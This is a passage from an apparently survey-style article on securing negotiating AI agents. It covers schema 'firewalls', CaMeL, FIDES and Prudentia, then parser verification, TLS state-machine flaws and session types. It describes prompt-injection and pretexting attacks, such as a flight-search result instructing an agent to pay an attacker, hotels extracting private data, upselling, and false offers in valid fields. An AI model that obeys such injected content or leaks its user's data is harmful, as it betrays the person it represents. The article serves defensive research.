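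Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about four points in the privacy tests and three in the security tests, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. Averaged across all three domains, GPT-5's coverage during privacy attacks fell more clearly, from 96.6% ± 0.7 to 91.5% ± 1.7.

Protection was also somewhat weaker outside travel. Across all three domains, 16.8% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded, down from 72.9%. Security attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time, slightly above the paper's figure of "under 4%". The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on travel.

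They also compared the firewalls with their own version of AirGapAgent, an earlier defense that either shares a piece of data in full or blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the two firewalls. This gap overstates the firewalls' advantage because the comparison used only the two travelers whose conversations had shaped the firewalls' rules. AirGapAgent also left the provider's messages in free text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from making data less precise.

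The rules also worked for other people. With GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time against those two travelers and 9.1% against two others, a difference well within the margin of error. Rules based on less data also worked in a small trial, where at most one in 12 attacks of either kind succeeded.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which also converts outside content to a fixed schema. In one example, a flight search returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500, and the schema keeps it out. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 4% of the time with AgentSandbox and 44% without it. But AgentSandbox also gives each task a temporary agent with minimal data and filters that agent's replies, so the reduction can't be attributed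 to the schema alone.

### More than a hundred fields

The three languages in the firewall study have between 112 and 217 keys each, compared with six fields in the hotel's offer at the start. Even with two possible values per field, 112 fields would allow about 5 × 10³³ messages, far too many to test one by one. The program can still check any given message easily, because it can check each field separately.

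A large vocabulary also lets an attacker ask for more information. The travel language has fields that request passengers' names and dietary requirements, and a hostile hotel can set these to "yes" whether or not it needs the information. The researchers didn't test smaller languages, so their results don't show how much protection a hotel language with a dozen fields would add, or how many useful offers it would rule out.

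The model that drafted each language worked from eight harmless sample conversations per domain, so even 217 keys cover only what came up in them. If nobody in those conversations traded a late checkout for breakfast, the language probably has no way to propose that trade. ConVerse wouldn't penalize this omission, because it scores whether the plan is complete and suits the user, not whether the agent found a better deal than the ones in the catalog.

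### Attackers who know about the firewalls

The provider's agent could adjust its approach during a conversation, but its goals came from a list written for unprotected agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues report no attacks designed to get around the firewalls. Gomaa and colleagues had already suggested that human testers or automated searches might find attacks their own methods missed.

Defenses can look much stronger before anyone targets them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed one combination of defenses every time and 12 others with similar ease. Those defenses relied on a model to resist or detect an attack. The checking program doesn't rely on a model, so no choice of words will make it accept an unknown key. A determined attacker would therefore concentrate on what the language permits.

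The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded, although it compared each conversation with a prepared list of private facts and attack goals. Abdelnabi and colleagues say ConVerse's results were stable with other judges, but the agreement check in the 2025 version of *ConVerse* covered ratings of hotels and other options, not verdicts on attacks. In the firewall study, each model played both the user's agent and the attacker, so GPT-5's high attack success rates without protection may partly reflect its skill as an attacker.

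All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist pretexts better without a firewall, which would reduce its benefit. They may also be better at finding harmful messages that use only valid fields.

### Lies in valid fields

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every attack that got past both firewalls. In most of the privacy failures, the agent shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities". In others, a permitted field contained more than its name suggested. For example, an insurance agent may need the user's recent claims, but the records of those claims also listed specific equipment and amounts.

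About three-quarters of the security failures were successful upselling, mostly in insurance. The provider offered a real product in the correct format, and the agent accepted it even though the user didn't need it. In the remaining quarter, the agent made a mistake without prompting from the provider. For example, when one user asked it to tell a manager about some unavailable dates, it also included details of the vacation.

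A provider could also fill valid fields with false information, such as an invented rating or a price it doesn't intend to honor. The researchers don't claim to stop this attack, and they admit that the firewall may make it worse, because a pushy message might make an agent suspicious, while the same false offer looks ordinary as a list of fields. They add that this only matters if the agent would have noticed the pressure and resisted it.

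The paper treats false offers as ordinary fraud, which markets already limit through booking confirmations, legal liability and reviews. That is reasonable for an established hotel on a large booking site, but less so for a new agent run by a stranger. The paper suggests checking numbers against trusted sources and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. The price field in its travel language has no minimum or maximum, so the checking program would accept that offer.

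Some claims are much easier to check than others. The traveler's software can compare the agreed price with the final bill before paying, and it can look up a star rating if it has the hotel's real name. An agent that sees only `hotel_1` can't know that the place is a hostel. But there may be no outside source for the claims that affect bargaining the most, such as the number of rooms left or the lowest price the hotel would accept.

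### Deciding on actions before reading the message

Two other defenses let an agent handle free text but limit what the text can make it do. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one language model plans the whole task from the user's request alone, while a second reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Before each action, ordinary software checks where the data came from and whether the action may use it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.

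The other is FIDES, from Microsoft (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that depends on untrusted data becomes untrusted too. FIDES stores the hotel's message under a variable name and shows the main model only the name, so the model can pass the message on without reading it. If the model does read the message, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and a policy can block the model from paying.

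FIDES also offers a compromise that resembles fixed fields. The main model can send a separate model a question about the hidden message and limit the reply to yes or no, or to one option from a short list. The reply to "Has the hotel accepted €140?" is a single bit, too little to contain an instruction. A hostile message can still cause the separate model to give the wrong answer.

In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on, after Costa and colleagues set aside three cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. On travel tasks without attacks, FIDES completed 41% and the ordinary agent 70%, though FIDES reached 68% with a stronger model, o1. These results aren't evidence for fixed fields, because the version tested didn't limit replies to yes or no or a choice from a list. Few of the benchmark's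 tasks needed such limits.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that neither defense suits open conversations between agents, because both assume that trusted input, such as the user's request, can determine the agent's actions in advance. A traveler can't specify every step of a negotiation before knowing what the hotel will say. If the hotel offers free parking instead of a lower price, the agent has to take that into account.

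The objection applies better to CaMeL than to FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, while a FIDES agent can look at the results and accept restrictions on its later actions. A FIDES agent could therefore negotiate by asking a series of narrow questions about each message. That would be close to what the firewall does, except that the agent would choose the questions as it went along instead of using a list of fields set beforehand.

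Kolluri and colleagues built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia, which takes the security rules into account when it plans. Using o3-mini, it completed 59% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving every action based on it. Vouching once works well for a to-do list in a colleague's email. In a negotiation, every counteroffer is new data from someone with opposing interests, so the traveler might have to vouch for each one.

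Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers. FIDES has limitations that would matter for bargaining. Once an untrusted message enters the agent's context, FIDES normally treats the rest of the session as untrusted. The separate model can answer single questions but can't hold a longer conversation. FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label its source, though Microsoft is considering changing this default.

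### Bargaining without the words

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes closer to haggling than ConVerse or AgentDojo. Like Liu's study, it tests how faithfully agents bargain for the people they represent. The language models succeeded in 6% to 75% of cases, while a simple rule-based program that used only the observable state of the negotiation succeeded in 92%. This suggests that an agent can often succeed without reading the other side's prose, although some of the program's success may come from rules that suited these scenarios. Because the comparison changes both the negotiator and what it reads, it doesn't show how much a language model would improve if it received only fixed fields.

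An agent that exchanges only prices can still reveal its limit. Suppose the traveler's agent offers €120, €135, €142.50 and €146.25, each time closing half the remaining gap to its ceiling. The hotel can work out that the ceiling is €150. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) studies this kind of leak, which can also come from the timing of offers. Rani's solution adds randomness to the agent's concessions and mathematically limits how much they can reveal. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, it made an opponent's guesses about private limits 43% to 50% less accurate, while the success rate and the value of the deals to the agent stayed above 90%.

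## How can the parser and the order of messages be checked?

Fixed fields protect the traveler only if the software reads them correctly and accepts each message only at a point in the negotiation where it makes sense. Even in the smallest language, a parser that turns €140 into €14,000 can ruin a deal, and so can software that lets the hotel accept its own offer. Programmers can look for such errors by testing and rule some of them out with mathematical proofs. Both methods also work on large languages, and AI has recently made proofs much less work, so careful checking might replace some of the restriction that LangSec recommends.

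### Generating the parser

Generating a parser from its grammar lets people review the grammar instead of the code. The LangSec website lists several tools for this. One of them, Hammer, lets programmers write a grammar inside an ordinary program. Its developers used LangSec's methods to build a parser for DNP3, a complicated protocol for industrial control systems, and report that it withstood fuzzing that broke other implementations. Another tool, McHammer, also generates the code that writes messages and automatically encodes special characters, which would handle the apostrophe in a guest's surname.

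A generator can have bugs too. *EverParse*, by Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, addresses this by generating parsers with proofs that they never read or write outside their memory, that parsing a correctly written message recovers exactly what the sender wrote, and that each message has only one binary form.

To use EverParse, a developer describes the format in a small language called 3d. In an example from Microsoft's *EverParse*, a size field gives the number of bytes that follow and can't exceed 1,024. Each message in those bytes starts with a number that determines which fields come next. According to Project Everest's *3d*, the tool's manual, the generated C code includes a validator that checks whether the input contains a valid message. Because the description defines how the size relates to the content, the validator compares the two, which OpenSSL's programmers forgot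 to do in Heartbleed.

Every network packet that passes through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, first goes through code that EverParse generated, according to a talk at the LangSec Workshop. Developers have also used EverParse for TLS and website certificates. The speaker said one of the main challenges was writing the formal specification, which developers had to work out from existing standards and code.

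Most of these uses involved flat formats, in which each field has a label, a length and a value. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) introduced PulseParse, a library that extends the approach to richer formats, including some recursive ones. Recursive formats would suit offers with nested conditions.

### Fuzzing and comparing parsers

Fuzzing needs no specification, because a fuzzer feeds a program semi-random input and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. But a fuzzer can miss bugs even of the kind it is designed to detect, as all four fuzzers tested on the Contiki-ng network stack did. It also can't detect that €14,000 is the wrong price, because a program can misread a number without crashing.

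Differential testing compares two parsers on the same input. If they report different prices, at least one has a bug or the specification is unclear. If both make the same mistake, the test won't detect it.

Real programs can be hard to compare. Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that shotgun parsing keeps many of them from ever building a complete structure from a message. One program they saw parsed its input by searching the text for a keyword. Differences can also arise after parsing. In the Android Master Key bug, the two programs stored file names in different kinds of table. When two names were identical, one table returned the first and the other returned the last.

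Tests also need to include invalid messages. Zoom's chat system had a flaw in 2022 because two XML parsers both accepted an invalid character. One parser read it as a single character and the other as three, so an attacker could send one chat message that the recipient's software treated as two. Ali and Smith found many similar cases, in which parsers interpreted invalid input differently when they should have rejected it.

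Their survey also revives an old result that weakens LangSec's reason for stopping at deterministic languages. Although equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, a procedure can decide whether two of them accept the same messages and also give them the same structure, even if parsing requires guessing. It puts brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, which makes both languages deterministic, and then compares them. For the ambiguous offer from earlier, the two grammars would give:

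```
[if breakfast then [if parking then 150 else 140]]
[if breakfast then [if parking then 150] else 140]
```

The brackets show the dispute over who pays €140. But each grammar must allow only one reading. Otherwise, two parsers could follow the same grammar and still read a message differently. Developers also have to write the grammars down, and the procedure may report a difference when two grammars only organize the same content differently.

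It also cannot detect when two programs parse a message's structure the same way but interpret its meaning differently. In one GitLab flaw, a server forwarded a web request as harmless, but the next server applied a header that changed what kind of request it was.

### One form for each message

In JSON, a sender can write the same price as `140.00`, `140.0` or `1.4e2`, put the fields in any order, and add spaces between them. But a digital signature covers the exact bytes that were signed. If the traveler's agent parses the hotel's signed offer and writes it out again before checking the signature, a missing zero will make the check fail.

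A canonical encoding gives each message exactly one valid byte form, a property EverParse proves for its formats. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020, sorts field names, removes optional spaces, prohibits repeated names and specifies how to write each number. Two agents that follow it will compute the same signature input from the same offer. Canonical encoding also helps an agent recognize repeated messages. Without it, a program that identifies requests by a fingerprint of their bytes could mistake a repeated payment request for a new one because of an extra space.

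Rejecting a malformed message is safer than converting it, because two programs may convert it differently. Such a difference caused a serious flaw in F5 network equipment in 2020. A front server checked web addresses before passing them to a second server. The second server removed certain text after a semicolon, but the front server did not, so an address that passed the front server's check could lead to a forbidden file.

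### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

EverParse requires developers to describe a format and replace their old parser. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude instead wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a verification company. All of the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

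The proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass input to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that no input smaller than 64 megabytes can make any of these programs crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks, so each one always finishes properly. A fuzzer running the same program can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

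The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. It therefore doesn't cover races between simultaneous requests, like those in AP2's sample code. It also covers only the functions that the test programs use. Rocq, a proof checker, verified every proof. In some cases Claude had to fix the library first. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it couldn't prove safe.

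OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports about 180 million lines of proofs. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. It also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published specification. This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes because it establishes what the output must be.

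Most of the 239 proofs don't go that far. A parser that keeps the wrong one of two prices could still satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors like this, where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

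### Do cheaper proofs make small languages less important?

Part of LangSec's case for small languages is that people can't reliably check the code for large ones. But Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change the economics of verification. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, so the mistake does no harm. A long, tangled parser is therefore a much smaller obstacle to this process than to a human auditor.

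Proofs that are easy to produce also weaken LangSec's argument from undecidability somewhat. Two companies need to compare only their own two grammars, not every possible pair, and an AI might find a proof for those two.

Deciding what to prove is the harder task. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck. In a test they describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the software that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm, and this model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's proofs avoid much of this risk by working on the compiled program, though they still depend on accurate models of the processor and of Linux.

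A correct proof can also be useless if its assumptions can never hold. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a language model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. Similarly, a proof that the traveler's agent never overpays after a valid acceptance would mean nothing if the specification accidentally made every acceptance invalid.

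In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to say which properties they have verified instead of calling a program "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but Keles, who is enthusiastic about the technology, largely agrees with them.

Small languages still help because a person can read the rules for the hotel's six fields and notice that they omit tax. A missing rule is much easier to overlook in a specification of several thousand lines, and a proof checker won't detect it. There is no specification of which sentences in the free-text note should change the agent's decision, so easier proofs don't make it any safer to pass the note to a language model.

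### Valid messages in the wrong order

Even a perfect parser checks only one message at a time. In 2015, two teams showed how much this misses by studying the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity.

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) tested TLS libraries with handshakes in which messages were missing or out of place. Java's standard library accepted a handshake that skipped the steps for proving the server's identity and turning on encryption. An attacker on the network could therefore impersonate any website, and the user's program would send the attacker unencrypted data. In another flaw, known as FREAK, several popular clients accepted a message containing a weak key, even though the message belonged to an outdated mode they hadn't requested.

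The team attributed these flaws to the way libraries combined TLS's many versions and options. Each option had its own correct sequence of messages, but the combined code also accepted mixtures of these sequences. The researchers wrote a replacement for the part of OpenSSL that tracks the sequence and proved the replacement correct. Removing options would also have helped, and TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped many of them.

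In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) tested TLS libraries without looking at their code. Their software sent each library messages in many different orders and used the replies to infer a state machine, a diagram of the stages the library could be in and the messages that moved it between them. Unexpected paths in the diagrams led them to new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's TLS library. Every library they tested had a different state machine, though all were supposed to follow the same standard. A diagram inferred from a limited number of tests can still miss a path that needs a longer sequence of messages than those tested.

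### A state machine for haggling

A simple negotiation has far fewer stages than TLS. Suppose the traveler's agent makes the first offer and the two sides then take turns.

| Stage | Valid message | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Traveler offers | Hotel's turn |
| Hotel's turn | Hotel offers | Traveler's turn |
| Hotel's turn | Hotel accepts | Agreed |
| Traveler's turn | Traveler offers | Hotel's turn |
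| Traveler's turn | Traveler accepts | Agreed |

Either side can also leave on its turn. The machine accepts this sequence: the traveler offers €130, the hotel offers €145, the traveler offers €140, and the hotel accepts. It rejects this one: the traveler offers €130, the hotel offers €145, and the hotel accepts. Every message in the rejected sequence is valid on its own, but a program that checked only the format might take the last message as agreement to the latest price and book the room at €145 without the traveler's consent.

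The table doesn't record the latest offer. A pure finite automaton would need a separate state for each of the 33 billion offers on each side's turn, or about 66 billion in all, so programmers store the offer in a variable instead. The software must also finish processing one message before it starts the next, to avoid the kind of race condition Louck found in payment code.

### Session types and BSPL

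Session types let a programming language check the order of messages before a program runs. An ordinary type might require a variable to hold a number. A session type, an idea that Kohei Honda introduced in 1993, specifies which messages a program may send or receive at each point in a conversation. The traveler's side of the negotiation could look like this:

```
Begin  = send offer, then Wait
Wait   = receive accept: end | leave: end | offer: Choose
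Choose = send    accept: end | leave: end | offer: Wait
```

The hotel's type is the same with "send" and "receive" swapped. If both programs pass the check, neither will send a message that the other isn't ready for. In 2008 Honda, Yoshida and Carbone extended the method to conversations among more than two parties, such as a traveler, a hotel and a payment company. However, the traveler's agent can't check a stranger's program, so it has to compare the hotel's messages with the type as they arrive, much as it would with the table.

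Basic session types let only one side choose the next step at any point. That is restrictive for a hotel that wants to withdraw an offer while the traveler is still thinking. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, took another approach with BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. BSPL has no fixed sequence of steps. Each message lists the information its sender must already know, marked "in", and the information it creates, marked "out". Here is a single offer in that style:

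```
Hotel -> Traveler: offer [out ID, out price]
Traveler -> Hotel: accept[in ID, in price, out result]
Traveler -> Hotel: reject[in ID, in price, out result]
```

The traveler's agent can't accept before it receives an offer, because it doesn't yet know the price. It also can't both accept and reject an offer, because either message sets the result, and each offer ID can have only one result. The hotel can't accept. Agents can enforce these rules using only the messages they have sent and received, even if the network delivers messages out of order.

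Now suppose the designers also let the hotel withdraw the offer, and the withdrawal creates a result just as an acceptance does. The two messages could cross in transit, leaving the hotel with a canceled offer and the traveler with a booking. Singh calls such a protocol unsafe and developed a way to detect the problem before anyone uses the protocol. The designers could avoid the problem by letting only the hotel create the result, for example by confirming each acceptance, but that would take an extra message.

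Neither session types nor BSPL limit what a message can contain, so they can't stop an instruction hidden in an expected reply.

### From the design to the running code

A correct design helps only if the software follows it, and Google's proofs about Signal, a secure messaging protocol, now connect the two. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code of Signal's reference software. The proofs show, for example, that the software authenticates the people in a conversation and that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. A proof about a parser couldn't establish these properties because they depend on the whole exchange.

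The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Signal also has goals that mathematicians had already defined precisely. A negotiation protocol has a few goals that can be defined precisely, such as never booking a room without an acceptance, but "getting a good deal" would be much harder to specify.

### What to do with an unexpected message

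Thomson and Schinazi's *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) supports stopping with an error when another program breaks the rules, whereas Postel's advice would favor ignoring a stray acceptance and carrying on. If programs stop with an error, the other program's developers are likely to notice the bug before others start to depend on it. For the traveler, ending the session also avoids a negotiation in which one side thinks the deal is done and the other is still haggling.

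A parser can be strict about errors and still follow explicit rules for extensions, which Thomson and Schinazi also recommend. But programs that rarely encounter new values often handle them badly, so Google's Chrome browser includes meaningless reserved values in its TLS handshakes. A server that wrongly rejects them fails at once, while its developers can still fix it. This works for extensions that a program can safely ignore, but not for a new field such as a cleaning fee, because an agent that ignored it would agree to a price it hadn't read.
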